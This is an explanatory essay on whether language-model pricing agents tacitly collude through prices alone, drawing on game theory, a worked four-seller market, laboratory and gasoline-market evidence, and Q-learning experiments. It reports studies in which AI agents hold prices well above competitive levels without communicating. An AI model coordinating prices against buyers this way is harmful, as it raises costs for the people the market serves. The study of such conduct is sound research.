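# Do capable language model agents signal and coordinate through their actions alone?

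## How a move can carry a message

Tacit coordination happens when players reach matching or mutually profitable choices without exchanging messages. Economists have studied it mainly among sellers, who all earn more if prices stay high but usually break the law if they openly agree to keep them high. Since late 2023, researchers have had agents built on large language models act as the sellers. Each agent sets one seller's price and sees what the others charged every round, but cannot message them. Prices in these experiments often settle well above the competitive level.

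Why this happens is in dispute. One view is that an agent raises its price as a message, which the others understand and answer. Another is that the agents choose the same price because they were trained in much the same way, without any message passing between them. A third is that agents read each other's moves poorly, or do so well only under narrow conditions. All three views could each explain the same steady high prices, so telling them apart takes some theory and a market small enough to calculate by hand.

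### Repeated games and a market with four sellers

In a repeated game, the same players face the same strategic situation many times and can react to what happened before. A seller that will meet its rivals again therefore has to consider how they will respond to today's price, while a seller that will never meet them again should charge whatever earns the most today.

Lawyers distinguish explicit collusion, in which sellers communicate an agreement to each other, from tacit collusion, in which they hold prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. *AI and collusion* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes an explicit case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and then used pricing software to carry out the deal. Software that follows a leader's price and punishes price cuts, with no agreement behind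 it, is harder to classify. The British prohibition applies only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or "concerted practice", though the CMA may still be able to intervene through a market investigation. According to Harrington's *A theory of collusion with partial mutual understanding* (2017), American courts look for a "meeting of minds", which nobody can observe directly. Sellers might reach one through prices alone. In a 2002 case about corn syrup, Judge Richard Posner described a price rise that rivals match as "the offer of a unilateral contract that the offerees accept by raising their prices".

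For the arithmetic, take the market that Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, built for language model agents. Four sellers each offer one product of quality 2 that costs 1 to make. If seller *i* charges $p_i$, its share of the buyers is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{(2-p_j)/0.25} + 1}$$

and its profit for the round is $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$. The 1 at the end of the denominator stands for people who buy nothing. The 0.25 measures differentiation, meaning how attached buyers are to a particular product, and at this value they switch readily to whoever is cheaper.

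Two prices serve as yardsticks. The Nash price, 1.33, is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. The monopoly price, 2.05, would maximize the four sellers' joint profit. The formula gives these profits for the situations that matter below:

| Prices in the round | Profit of the seller that stands apart | Profit of each other seller |
|---|---|---|
| All four at 1.33 (Nash) | – | 0.082 |
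| One at 2.05, three at 1.33 | 0.019 | 0.106 |
| Three at 2.05, one still at 1.33 | 0.268 | 0.047 |
| One at 1.605, three at 2.05 | 0.355 | 0.103 |
| All four at 2.05 (monopoly) | – | 0.201 |

Most studies boil a market down to a collusion index, which rescales average profit so that 0 is the Nash profit and 1 the monopoly profit:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

If all four sellers charge 1.70, each earns 0.163 and the index is 0.68. The index can also be low because prices are too high. If all four charge 3.00, most buyers walk away, each seller earns only 0.034, and the index is about −0.4, although the remaining buyers pay far more than they would to a monopolist. The index also barely reflects a price rise by one seller alone, which is the event that matters most for the question of messages. If one seller jumps to 2.05 alone, that seller's loss and the others'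 gains almost cancel, and the index is 0.02.

### How the two kinds of agent choose a price

Before language models, most experiments on pricing software used a tabular learner, an algorithm (usually Q-learning) that keeps a table with one estimated value for each combination of situation and action. The situation might be the prices that all sellers charged last round. The learner looks up the row for the current situation and usually takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes tries another at random. It then moves the value of the chosen action toward the profit that followed. It starts with no information about markets, not even that the other prices in its table are set by rivals. The table grows quickly. With four sellers, 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, there are 50,625 situations and about 760,000 entries to fill by trial and error.

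*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a setup that most later work follows. In its experiments, run with GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024, each agent receives a written goal (maximize long-run profit), the unit cost, a record of up to 100 past rounds, and the plans and insights it wrote down the round before. Every round, it writes out its reasoning, a price, and new notes for its next turn, which it needs because the model keeps no memory between calls. Nobody gives the agent the demand formula, tells it that its rival is a computer, or suggests cooperating or retaliating. The prices are the only link between the agents. Unlike the tabular learner, this agent was trained on a great deal of text about business, quite possibly including textbook chapters on price wars and collusion. That training could help it understand a rival's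 move, but it could equally make two copies of the model behave alike without any understanding.

### Why patience is not enough

Suppose all four sellers charge 2.05. Each is tempted to undercut the others. Lee works through a cut to 1.50, which raises the seller's profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The most profitable cut is slightly smaller, to about 1.605, and raises profit to 0.355.

What might hold the seller back is the prospect of the others' response. The simplest threat in the theory is the grim trigger: everyone charges 2.05 as long as everyone always has, and after any cut everyone goes back to 1.33 for good. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to a profit next round relative to the same profit now. Staying at 2.05 is worth at least as much as cutting if

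$$\frac{0.201}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 0.355 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times 0.082$$

which works out to δ ≥ (0.355 − 0.201)/(0.355 − 0.082), or about 0.56. A seller that values next round's profit at 56 percent or more of today's has no reason to cut. The figure depends on the market. In the textbook version with identical products, where the slightest undercut captures every buyer, an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the threshold as 1 − 1/N, which for four sellers is 0.75.

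Prompts seldom give language model agents a number for δ. They use a phrase such as "over the long run", so an agent's patience depends on how it interprets the phrase. Agents do seem to respond to this wording in the direction the theory predicts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) instructed pairs of agents running the open model DeepSeek-R1 to maximize profit over longer or shorter horizons. Pairs given the longer horizon settled on prices about 22 percent above the competitive level, while those given the shorter horizon settled roughly at that level.

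But the same calculation also works for other prices. At δ = 0.56 the grim trigger can sustain 1.90, 1.70 (which needs a δ of only about 0.33), or any other common price between the Nash and monopoly levels, which makes more than seventy prices in whole cents. Charging 1.33 forever is also an equilibrium, a set of plans from which no player gains by departing alone. The general result is called the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, almost any division of profits that leaves each of them better off than it could guarantee on its own can last as an equilibrium.

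The theorem shows that many outcomes can last, but not which of them the players will reach. Farrell (2023), in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, points out that an equilibrium assumes all players already share an understanding of how everyone will play. Without that understanding, the threats meant to keep prices up can bring them down. Suppose two sellers both want to cooperate, but one thinks the agreed price is $100 and the other thinks it is $101. The second seller mistakes the first's opening price for cheating, and a price war starts in round two. Farrell suspects that in practice the hard part is usually reaching an understanding, and much less often resisting the temptation to cheat on it.

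Human sellers sometimes learn to coordinate through their prices. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) follows the gasoline stations of Perth, Australia, through a transition of about three years. During that time BP, the largest retailer, used price leadership and trial price moves to establish two conventions: prices would jump on Thursdays and then fall by two cents a liter a day. The paper also notes that economists know little about how collusion starts, because most of the evidence comes from cartels whose members talked. Signals and focal points are the two main candidate explanations.

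### Four explanations for matching high prices

**A signal by action** is a move that a player expects to lower its immediate payoff but makes in order to change what another player expects or does. In the four-seller market, the obvious signal is for one seller to raise its price from 1.33 to 2.05 alone. Its profit for that round drops from 0.082 to 0.019, a loss of about 0.06. If all three rivals follow, it earns 0.12 more in each later round than it did before the increase, so it recovers the loss within one round. If the seller expects the new price to last ten rounds, the increase is worthwhile even with a one-in-nineteen chance that the others follow (ignoring discounting, and assuming that it goes straight back to 1.33 if they don't).

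Signaling therefore looks inexpensive, but two things discourage it. First, all three rivals have to follow. If two do and one stays at 1.33, the leader earns 0.047, less than it had at the start, while the holdout earns 0.268, more than it would at the monopoly price. Second, every seller would rather someone else went first, since a lone leader earns 0.019 while its rivals earn 0.106. Harrington and Zhao (2012), in *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, analyze this waiting game for two players, each of whom may be patient or short-sighted and doesn't know which the other is. Only a patient player would ever raise its price, so a raise shows that a player is patient, and each round without one makes that less likely. Suppose a player initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is patient, and patient players raise with a 30 percent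 chance each round. After one round without a raise, the estimate falls to 41 percent. Harrington and Zhao show that the chance of cooperation starting shrinks with every such round but never reaches zero, and that two patient players may still wait forever. Harrington's later paper adds that even sellers who all believe that rivals will match a price rise will stop short of the highest price they could sustain, because someone has to pay for each increase.

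These models assume that the players know what a price rise means, but real agents might not. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language models a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light at no cost, and the other sees only the light and has to name the animal. Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for a cat, but GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. In their written reasoning, both treated their own reading as the usual or natural one. A price rise is a less arbitrary signal than a light, since it points toward an outcome both sides would profit from, but a rival could still take it for a mistake or an experiment.

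If signaling is at work, one seller should raise its price first after prices have settled at a low level, and lose money by doing so. The others should raise theirs in later rounds. If none of them do, the first seller should eventually lower its price again. If an experimenter deletes the first seller's increase from the record the others see, they should keep their prices low.

**A focal point** is an option that players choose because it stands out and each expects the other to see that it does. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models, arguing that Nash equilibrium alone does not explain how well people coordinate. *Odd Prices at Retail Gasoline Stations* (2015) describes a further use in pricing, where a conspicuous number gives rivals a reason to stop there. When a price does not stand out,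 rivals are tempted to undercut it by a cent or two, and each cut encourages another, with no obvious place to stop.

In the four-seller market, each seller earns 0.200 at a price of exactly 2.00 and 0.201 at the monopoly price, so agents that merely liked round numbers would score 0.99 on the collusion index without knowing anything about demand. Fish and colleagues guarded against such effects by varying the currency unit, multiplying all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10. At a scale of 3.2, the equivalent of 2.00 is 6.40, which is not a round number. If focal points explain the matching, prices should cluster on conspicuous numbers, often from the first round and with no leader taking a loss, and they should move to new conspicuous numbers when the scale changes.

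A seller using a **reward and punishment strategy** keeps its price high while its rival does and lowers it after the rival cuts. Under the harshest version, the grim trigger, the seller never raises its price again, while milder versions let it do so after a few rounds. The strategy explains how a high price lasts but not how the sellers reached it, so it competes less with the other explanations than it might seem to.

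A threat to punish price cuts is hard to detect because a threat that works never has to be carried out, so a chart of steady prices shows no punishments. An experimenter has to force a cut and watch the response. Even then, a lower price in response proves little. If one seller drops from 2.05 to 1.60, a short-sighted rival, who thinks only about the next round, would also cut, to about 1.50, to win back customers. But a short-sighted seller would not hold at 2.05 before the cut, passing up the extra 0.15 from undercutting, or return to 2.05 some rounds after it, so the experimenter should look for those behaviors. If the others stay at 2.05 after a forced cut, no punishment strategy is holding the price up, whatever the agents may have written about price wars.

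**A shared default** is a choice that agents make alike because they were trained alike, without either reacting to the other. Lee's opening rounds from September 2026 are a clear example. With no history to react to, every agent running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite asked 3.00 and every agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 asked 2.50, in all 220 instances of each. Unlike a player at a focal point, who picks a number because they expect the other player to pick it, an agent with a default would pick its number against any opponent or none. If a shared default explains the matching, it should be strongest in self-play, where every seller runs the same model, and weaker when models from different companies meet. Matching should also persist when the rival's past prices are scrambled, which would destroy a signal.

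These explanations can occur together. Four copies of one model could open at 2.50 by default, drift down to 2.00 because it is a round number, and stay there because each expects retaliation for a cut. Keppo and colleagues argue that the mechanism matters little for policy, since high prices harm buyers whatever the cause and no one can inspect the reasoning of human executives either. That is fair about the harm, but what would bring prices down depends on the mechanism. Requiring competitors to use different vendors' models should break up a shared default, but might not affect agents that can read each other's moves.

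### What must hold before a move counts as communication

Research on artificial agents that do have a message channel has run into a similar problem. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two requirements. "Positive signaling" means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it sees or does. "Positive listening" means that the messages change another agent's behavior. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on small games and found a case in which the messages reliably predicted the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. Looking only at the sender would have wrongly suggested that the agents were communicating.

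Pricing agents have no separate channel for messages. They use the same act to send a message and to earn money, which calls for a stricter test with three conditions.

The sender must have expected to lose by the move in that round. An actual loss is not enough, because a tabular learner that tries 2.05 at random loses the same 0.06 as a deliberate leader. The price alone doesn't show what the sender expected either. A seller that jumps to 2.05 because it thinks the others are about to jump in the same round is not trying to change their minds. Some experiments with people therefore ask each seller to forecast its rivals' prices. The condition is deliberately strict and will miss some real messages. Harrington mentions bidders in American spectrum auctions who communicated with rivals at practically no cost by adding a few digits to multi-million-dollar bids. But requiring an expected loss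 rules out the most ordinary alternative explanation, that the move was simply the most profitable one that round.

The receiver must also have changed its play because of the move. In a market, some reaction is automatic. When one seller jumps to 2.05 and the other two stay put, the most profitable one-round price for the remaining seller rises from 1.33 to about 1.36, because the seller at 2.05 is no longer a serious competitor. A follower that goes to 1.36 has responded to its sales figures, but its profit in that round cannot explain a move to 2.05. One way to check for a response to the message, based on Lowe and colleagues' measure of listening, is to swap the message for a different one, hold everything else fixed, and see how far the other agent's choice probabilities shift. They also warn against pooling across situations, since an agent that listens but responds differently in different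 circumstances can show no correlation between messages and actions on average.

Finally, the outcome must be one that would have been different without the move. A rival might follow a leader up to 2.05 in a market that was heading there anyway, for instance because the other agents' notes already contained plans to raise prices next round. Researchers can check this by replaying the same situation, which is possible with software agents but not with human sellers. Fish and colleagues reset a finished run to a chosen round, change one thing, and let the agent choose again. Because language models answer with some randomness, one rerun is not enough, and the comparison has to be between many reruns with the leader's move and many without it.

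## What human sellers achieve with prices alone

Experimenters can pay human sellers to forecast their rivals' prices, then use the forecasts to check whether a seller who raised its price expected to lose money by doing so. Other experiments vary the number of sellers, whether they can talk, and how long they play. These results provide a baseline for software by showing how many people can keep prices high without talking and how many rounds they need.

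### Telling a signal from a bad guess

Davis, Korenok and Reilly (2009), in *Cooperation without Coordination*, put students in charge of three competing sellers. Each seller has four units, which cost $2 apiece. A computerized buyer takes seven units per round at any price up to $6, starting with the cheapest. Two sellers can supply eight units between them, so the seller with the highest price sells nothing. Sellers cannot charge less than $3, which is also the Nash price, because at any higher common price a seller gains by undercutting the others by a cent. Each seller earns an average of $2.33 per round if all charge $3 and $9.33 if all charge $6, in laboratory dollars worth one cent each. The students knew the costs and the demand, and they saw all three prices after every round.

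The sellers played 120 rounds of at most 12 seconds each, then changed rivals and played 120 more. In the second set, each seller also forecast the highest price that either rival would charge in the next round. A forecast within five cents of the actual price earned an extra $1. Forecasting had no significant effect on price levels.

Suppose a seller forecasts $4.20 and charges $4.50. They expect to be the most expensive seller and earn nothing from sales. Only an extreme gambler would do this to profit that round, so Davis and colleagues count it as an intentional signal inviting the others to charge more.

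Earlier researchers had to guess sellers' intentions from their prices. Durham, McCabe and colleagues, in *Oligopoly Competition in Fixed Cost Environments* (2004), counted a price as a signal if it was at least as high as the lowest price that had failed to attract a buyer in the previous round. In the three-seller market, this roughly means any price above the previous round's highest. The measure works only if sellers expect their rivals to repeat their last prices. When prices are rising, a seller who goes from $4.20 to $4.40 while expecting a rival at $4.60 is just keeping up, but the increase is counted as a signal. The measure also misses a seller who stays at $5.00 when prices are falling and both rivals are expected to drop to $4.70, even though that seller is giving up a round's sales to slow the decline. Sellers rarely expected their rivals to repeat their prices. Outside markets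 stuck at $3, only 11 percent of their forecasts matched the rivals' previous highest price.

By the forecast measure, the 48 sellers sent 998 signals, about 21 each, or roughly one every six rounds. The older measure finds only 453 in the same markets. In 128 of those 453 cases, the seller had expected a rival to charge even more, so the price was not a signal. The older measure also misses 674 of the 998 intended signals, about two-thirds.

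A signal can go unnoticed, as it did in 275 cases where a rival happened to charge more than the seller who was signaling. Davis and colleagues therefore also looked at the 631 intended signals that visibly priced the sender out of the market. In the round after one of these, the average selling price was about 21 cents higher than the previous price alone would predict. So people send costly signals through prices, and their rivals respond, at least for a round.

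Surprisingly, this signaling seems to have had little to do with which markets ended up with high prices. On the collusion index, the markets averaged 0.29 without forecasts and 0.39 with them, but they varied widely, and the number of signals in a market explained essentially none of the variation. The most collusive market with forecasts scored 0.77 with only 15 visible signals, while another scored 0.07 with 56. Davis and colleagues suggest that a seller who sees a rival's high price may suspect the rival of trying to get others to raise their prices so that it can undercut them, or may trust the rival's intentions and still prefer to take the sales.

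How gently sellers competed was a better predictor of collusion. For each seller, Davis and colleagues measured the share of rounds in which the seller charged more than $3 and no more than five cents below the previous round's highest price. The market averages of this measure explained 63 percent of the variation in the collusion index. This could be circular, since a seller with gentle rivals may have less reason to undercut them. So the researchers invited back nine of the more cooperative sellers and nine of the more competitive ones, and grouped each type together without telling them. The cooperative groups scored 0.76 on the index, almost four times as high as the competitive groups and more than twice the average of the original markets. The sample was small, with nine sellers of each type, but the sellers largely kept their styles from one session to the next, with a correlation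 of 0.69.

Signaling may matter as well as disposition. A seller who follows a leader's increase in the next round scores as cooperative for that round, so part of the disposition may be a willingness to answer signals. Davis and colleagues expect that more signals from the same sellers would often bring more cooperation. Counting price increases is a poor way to find out whether signaling works, because sellers may signal dozens of times when the others ignore them but have little need to signal again if the first attempt succeeds. It is more informative to look at what the others do after an increase, and whether they are still doing it ten rounds later.

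### Two are few and four are many

Experimental economists have a rule of thumb about the number of sellers, "two are few and four are many", from the title of a 2004 paper by Huck, Normann and Oechssler. They ran markets with two to five sellers, who chose quantities rather than prices, and reviewed many similar experiments. Pairs sometimes colluded without talking, but four sellers were usually enough to prevent it.

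Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, tested how much of the difficulty comes from sellers being unable to talk. In their experiment, 168 students at the University of Exeter sold identical products that cost nothing to make. In each round, the seller with the lowest price served all 300 buyers, each willing to pay up to 100, and sellers who tied for the lowest price split the profit. Groups of two, four, six or eight sellers first played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 more with a minute to exchange typed messages before each round.

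The groups of four are a good test of whether patience is enough to sustain silent collusion. After the first 20 rounds, each round had a five-in-six chance of being followed by another, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.83. With a grim trigger, four sellers of identical products can sustain the monopoly price if δ is at least 0.75. Silent collusion at the monopoly price of 100 was therefore an equilibrium, but the average selling price was 6, compared with 81 when the same groups could talk.

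Sellers did try to raise prices. With eight sellers and no talking, the average posted price was 29, but the average selling price was 1.1. Posted prices were higher in groups of eight than in groups of four because more sellers were posting high prices as signals. Nearly all of these signals went unanswered, and a single seller who kept its price low could take the whole market.

Fonseca and Normann also reversed the order for some groups of four, letting them talk first and then making them continue in silence. Their prices averaged 89 with talk and 67 in the silent part, where they drifted down over time. Groups that were silent in both parts averaged only about 6 in the second, no better than in the first, so practice alone doesn't explain the difference. Once people had agreed on 100 in words, many of them could keep prices high by watching each other's moves. This is good evidence for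 Farrell's suspicion that reaching an understanding is harder than resisting the temptation to cheat.

*The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) compared three conditions at Chapman University in California. Some groups could not communicate. In others, sellers could not exchange words, but each could announce one non-binding price before the round. The rest could chat for a minute. The competitive price in these markets was 54 or 55, and the monopoly price was 102. Some pairs of sellers had equal costs, while in others one seller could make 18 units cheaply and the other only 6.

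The table gives the average prices in both experiments on one scale, where 0% is the competitive price and 100% is the monopoly price. The Chapman figures are for rounds 21 to 40, when the players had some experience.

| Market | Prices only | Price announcements | Free chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exeter, 2 sellers | 50 | – | 94 |
| Exeter, 4 sellers | 6 | – | 81 |
| Exeter, 6 sellers | 3 | – | 65 |
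| Exeter, 8 sellers | 1 | – | 55 |
| Chapman, 2 equal sellers | 31 | 52 | 93 |
| Chapman, 2 unequal sellers | 17 | 33 | 95 |
| Chapman, 3 equal sellers | 3 | 6 | – |
| Chapman, 4 equal sellers | – | 9 | 82 |

Announcements helped only equal pairs to coordinate, even though they cost nothing and might have been expected to solve the problem of who goes first. Five of the 12 equal pairs settled close to the monopoly price, while five others stayed near the competitive price apart from some failed attempts to leave it. Because of this split, the average increase is not statistically significant, and the evidence that announcements help comes mostly from the few pairs that did very well. Unequal pairs charged more on average when they could announce prices, but the two sellers charged the same price in only about 3 of the last 20 rounds, and no unequal pair reached high and stable profits.

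Harrington and colleagues have a plausible explanation for each failure. Two sellers with equal costs have an obvious plan, which is to charge the same price and split the market. When costs differ, the best plan may involve unequal shares, which sellers cannot communicate by announcing a price. With three sellers, the second may believe the first's announcement of a high price but still worry that the third does not. Each seller needs some assurance that all the others have understood, and a price announcement doesn't provide it.

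Groups of three sellers seem unable to coordinate in the Chapman data, but in the markets that Davis and colleagues ran, they got about a third of the way to the monopoly profit. Several differences could explain this. The students in the earlier experiment had played a similar market before, had three times as many rounds, and traded in a simple market already known to produce high prices. Even so, only one of the 32 sequences settled on a single price, and that price was competitive. Three sellers seem to be a borderline case, where the outcome depends a good deal on the details of the market.

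### What changes over 1,200 rounds

Most of these experiments lasted 40 to 120 rounds, which may be too few for people to reach a common understanding. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) shortened each round to four seconds and ran 1,200 of them with 72 students in Santa Cruz. The students changed partners every 400 rounds.

The students chose how much to produce, in groups of two or three. The more a group produced in total, the lower the price at which all its members sold, so producing less is like charging more in a pricing game. The students did not know how profits depended on output and saw only what everyone had produced and earned in the last round. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments are in a somewhat similar position, since they don't get the demand formula either.

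At first, students copied the seller who earned the most. Everyone sells at the same price, so as long as that price is above cost, the top earner is the seller who produces the most. Copying therefore raised total output and lowered everyone's profit. In the first 50 rounds, the median output in pairs was 4.5, compared with 3 in the Nash equilibrium and 0.1 at the joint monopoly.

Output then began to fall, reaching roughly the Nash level after about 100 rounds and nearly the monopoly level by round 300. It fell much faster after the change of partners, so the students had learned something they could use with a new person. In the last 400 rounds, the median output in pairs was 0.28, and the median profit corresponds to a collusion index of 0.98. Output also fell in groups of three, but not nearly as far. Their median output over the same rounds was 2.1, below the Nash level of 2.7, but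 their median profit corresponds to an index of only 0.13.

Friedman and colleagues fitted simple rules to the students' choices and found that students at first moved toward the output of the largest producer, but later moved toward the average output of their rivals, whatever those rivals had earned. The later rule works as a reward and punishment strategy even if nobody intends it as one. When a seller expands, the others soon expand too, which takes away the gain, and when a seller cuts back, the others follow. The students did not need to understand the game very well to behave this way. In a paid quiz at the end, most of them knew that a seller could profit by breaking away from the joint monopoly, but very few could identify the best response to the Nash output.

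In some groups, output began to fall when one student cut first to show the others that higher profits were available. In other groups, everyone changed course at about the same time. Not every cut by a student who moved first meets the strict definition of a signal by action, because some cuts raise the student's own profit. If both members of a pair produce the maximum of 6, each earns 10. A student who then cuts to about 2.5 earns roughly 20, which is more than before but less than the other student's 35. A seller sacrifices profit only by cutting below its most profitable output, and a record of outputs cannot show whether a student who doesn't know the formula expects to gain or lose.

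Groups of four sellers do not sustain collusion even with this much time. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion – A Comment*, repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with groups of two and four, using a more standard demand curve and keeping the same partners for all 1,200 rounds, which should have made collusion easier. Three of the six pairs kept output at the monopoly level, and the other three settled near the Nash level. None of the six groups of four colluded permanently. Their output fell for about 600 rounds and then stopped falling, and on average it was still above the Nash level, so competition was fiercer than the equilibrium predicts. One group's output came close to the monopoly level around round 800 and then rose again.

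### Gasoline stations

Outside the laboratory, firms have coordinated more successfully through prices, though slowly. The Perth gasoline market is an unusually clear example because its rules resemble those of an experiment. Each station must submit the next day's prices to the state government by 2 pm and keep them fixed for 24 hours. Retailers therefore set prices simultaneously, once a day, and can see all their rivals' past prices on a public website.

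Sellers arrived at the conventions that Byrne and de Roos describe, a jump on Thursdays followed by daily cuts of two cents, only after a costly failure. In April 2009 BP began raising prices at all its stations on Wednesdays, and its rivals followed on Thursdays. In August Caltex switched to Fridays and the others followed. BP kept jumping on Wednesdays for four more months, which left its stations 10 to 15 percent more expensive than their rivals for two days every week. In December BP moved its jumps to Fridays too, and the weekly pattern collapsed in a price war.

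The retailers then came close to holding a conversation through prices. For one week in March 2010, BP skipped its usual Wednesday increase and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The following week Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all raised prices on Thursday, while BP went back to leading on Wednesdays with some of its stations. Ten weeks later BP skipped Wednesday again. Caltex still raised prices on Thursday, but Woolworths and Coles waited until Friday. BP had in effect carried out the deletion test from the previous section, and the result suggests that Woolworths and Coles had been responding to the Wednesday increase and not just to the calendar. When BP repeated the trial later, Woolworths and Coles raised prices on Thursday without a leader, and in August 2012 BP stopped leading.

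BP's Wednesday increases also showed its rivals how high to raise their prices. In at least 90 percent of weeks, each main rival's median price on Thursday exactly matched the price BP's leading stations had set the day before. BP used this to raise its margin on those Wednesdays from 14.2 to 17 cents a liter in a little over two years, and the other retailers' margins rose with it. Retail margins in Perth rose by 19 to 64 percent relative to those in other Australian cities, depending on the comparison period. Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out that the retailers also communicated directly. But the retailers adjusted gradually and at different speeds, which looks more like learning from prices than carrying out an agreement.

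A later study, *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026), finds that gasoline retailers bargained over how to share profits, making offers and counteroffers only through prices on a common data platform. They did this for three years, through several kinds of price war, without settling on an arrangement. The price leaders then switched to a system in which they signaled each increase, and profits grew steadily. The transition took five years, raised margins by 30 percent and led to a federal antitrust case. In the textbook theory, price wars punish cheating, but the study finds that these wars also showed each firm its rivals' strategies, which helped the firms choose an arrangement. A drop in prices can therefore be part of the communication, and an observer who stopped watching during one of the wars might have concluded that coordination had failed.

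### Messages in the last three digits

Auctions let bidders send more detailed signals. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has sold radio licenses for many regions through simultaneous open auctions. Cramton and Schwartz reported in 2000 that firms in these auctions divided up licenses at low prices and, when rivals broke the tacit arrangement, punished them by bidding against them elsewhere. *Collusion via Signaling in Multiple Object Auctions with Complementarities* (Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, 2001) recounts that some bidders used the last three digits of a bid to identify themselves or to name the market where they would retaliate if a rival raised the bid. In 1997 the FCC fined one of them, Mercury PCS, $650,000.

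Bidders can also divide a market without a code. In one of Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's examples, two bidders compete for items A and B. The first values them at 38 and 8, the second at 36 and 29. If both bid up to their values, the first wins A for 36 and the second wins B for 8. Under the collusive strategy, each starts by bidding on the item it values most. Both choose A, and its price climbs to 8. The second bidder would then make at most 27 by bidding 9 for A, but 28 by taking B for 1, so it switches. Both then stop bidding, and the auctioneer collects 9 instead of 44. In laboratory auctions, pairs often colluded in similar ways, especially if they had played before, though their strategies often differed from the theoretical one. Groups of five showed no sign of collusion.

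### How much time people need

Sellers in Perth coordinated in a market with four large retailers and dozens of independent stations, yet in the laboratory even four sellers rarely coordinate without talking. BP's size probably explains part of the difference. It ran about 22 percent of the city's stations, and by early 2011 it could send the weekly signal with 12 to 16 of them, so most of its business bore no cost. A laboratory seller has only one price, so signalling puts its whole income for the round at risk. BP also had a reputation, since it had restarted the price cycle after each of three earlier breakdowns. Finally, economists are more likely to write case studies of cities where coordination succeeded than of markets where a leader tried for years and failed.

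Field and laboratory evidence agree better on how long coordination takes. The transition in Perth ran from April 2009 to August 2012, or about 1,200 daily prices, which matches the number of rounds in the longest experiments. People can respond to a rival's increase in the next round, but they usually take far longer to establish a lasting arrangement. Some pairs manage it within 40 rounds if they can announce prices, while pairs who start out ignorant of the market need a few hundred. Groups of four who had never talked did not manage it in 1,200 rounds. The comparison is limited because the laboratory sellers were students playing for perhaps $20 or $30, not managers with careers at stake. Still, if four language model agents reached the monopoly price within fifty rounds and stayed there, they would be doing what people in these experiments did only after talking.

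## What tabular learners do instead of signalling

Four tabular learners often keep prices high, which four people who cannot talk to each other rarely manage to do. The learners need hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error to get there, and economists disagree about whether the result counts as collusion. Researchers also disagree about what keeps the prices up, even though they can see in a learner's table what it would do in every possible situation, which they cannot do with a person or a language model.

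### One cell at a time

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment at the center of this debate. Its market uses the same demand formula as Lee's, but with two sellers instead of four, which puts the Nash price at 1.47 and the monopoly price at 1.93. Each seller chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It bases each choice only on the pair of prices from the previous round, which is called the state. There are 15 × 15 = 225 such pairs, so each seller's table has 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells.

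The number in a cell, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the seller's total discounted profit if it charges price $a$ in situation $s$ and picks the best-looking price in every later round. After each round, the learner updates the one cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here π is the profit the seller just earned, and $s'$ is the new situation the two prices created. The "max" term is the highest value in the row for $s'$, where $a'$ runs over the 15 prices available next. As before, δ is the weight on next round's profit, set at 0.95. The learning rate α, which is 0.15 in the main experiment, determines how far one experience moves the estimate.

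Suppose both sellers charged 1.47 last round, and every relevant cell in both tables contains 4.40, the value of earning 0.22 in every round forever (0.22/0.05). Seller A now happens to try 1.93 while B stays at 1.47, so A earns 0.114 and B earns 0.366. The two updates are

$$\text{A, for charging 1.93:}\quad 0.85 \times 4.40 + 0.15\,(0.114 + 0.95 \times 4.40) = 4.38$$

$$\text{B, for staying at 1.47:}\quad 0.85 \times 4.40 + 0.15\,(0.366 + 0.95 \times 4.40) = 4.42$$

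B's table records A's jump as a slightly better result for not moving, whereas a human rival might take it as an invitation to follow.

Each seller experiments less over time, picking a random price in round $t$ with probability $e^{-\beta t}$. In the main experiment $\beta$ is 0.000004, so 67 percent of choices are still random after 100,000 rounds and 2 percent after a million. Random choices alone update each cell about 20 times on average.

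Q-learning provably finds the best policy for a single learner in an unchanging environment, under certain conditions. Much less is known about several learners at once, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes. Each learner is part of the others' environment, which keeps changing as they learn.

### High prices after 850,000 rounds

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs for each combination of settings. They treated a pair as finished when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds in a row. Nearly all pairs finished, after 400,000 to several million rounds. With mid-range settings, the average was 850,000 rounds, which would take 97 years at one price an hour. The gasoline retailers in Perth needed about 1,200 daily prices.

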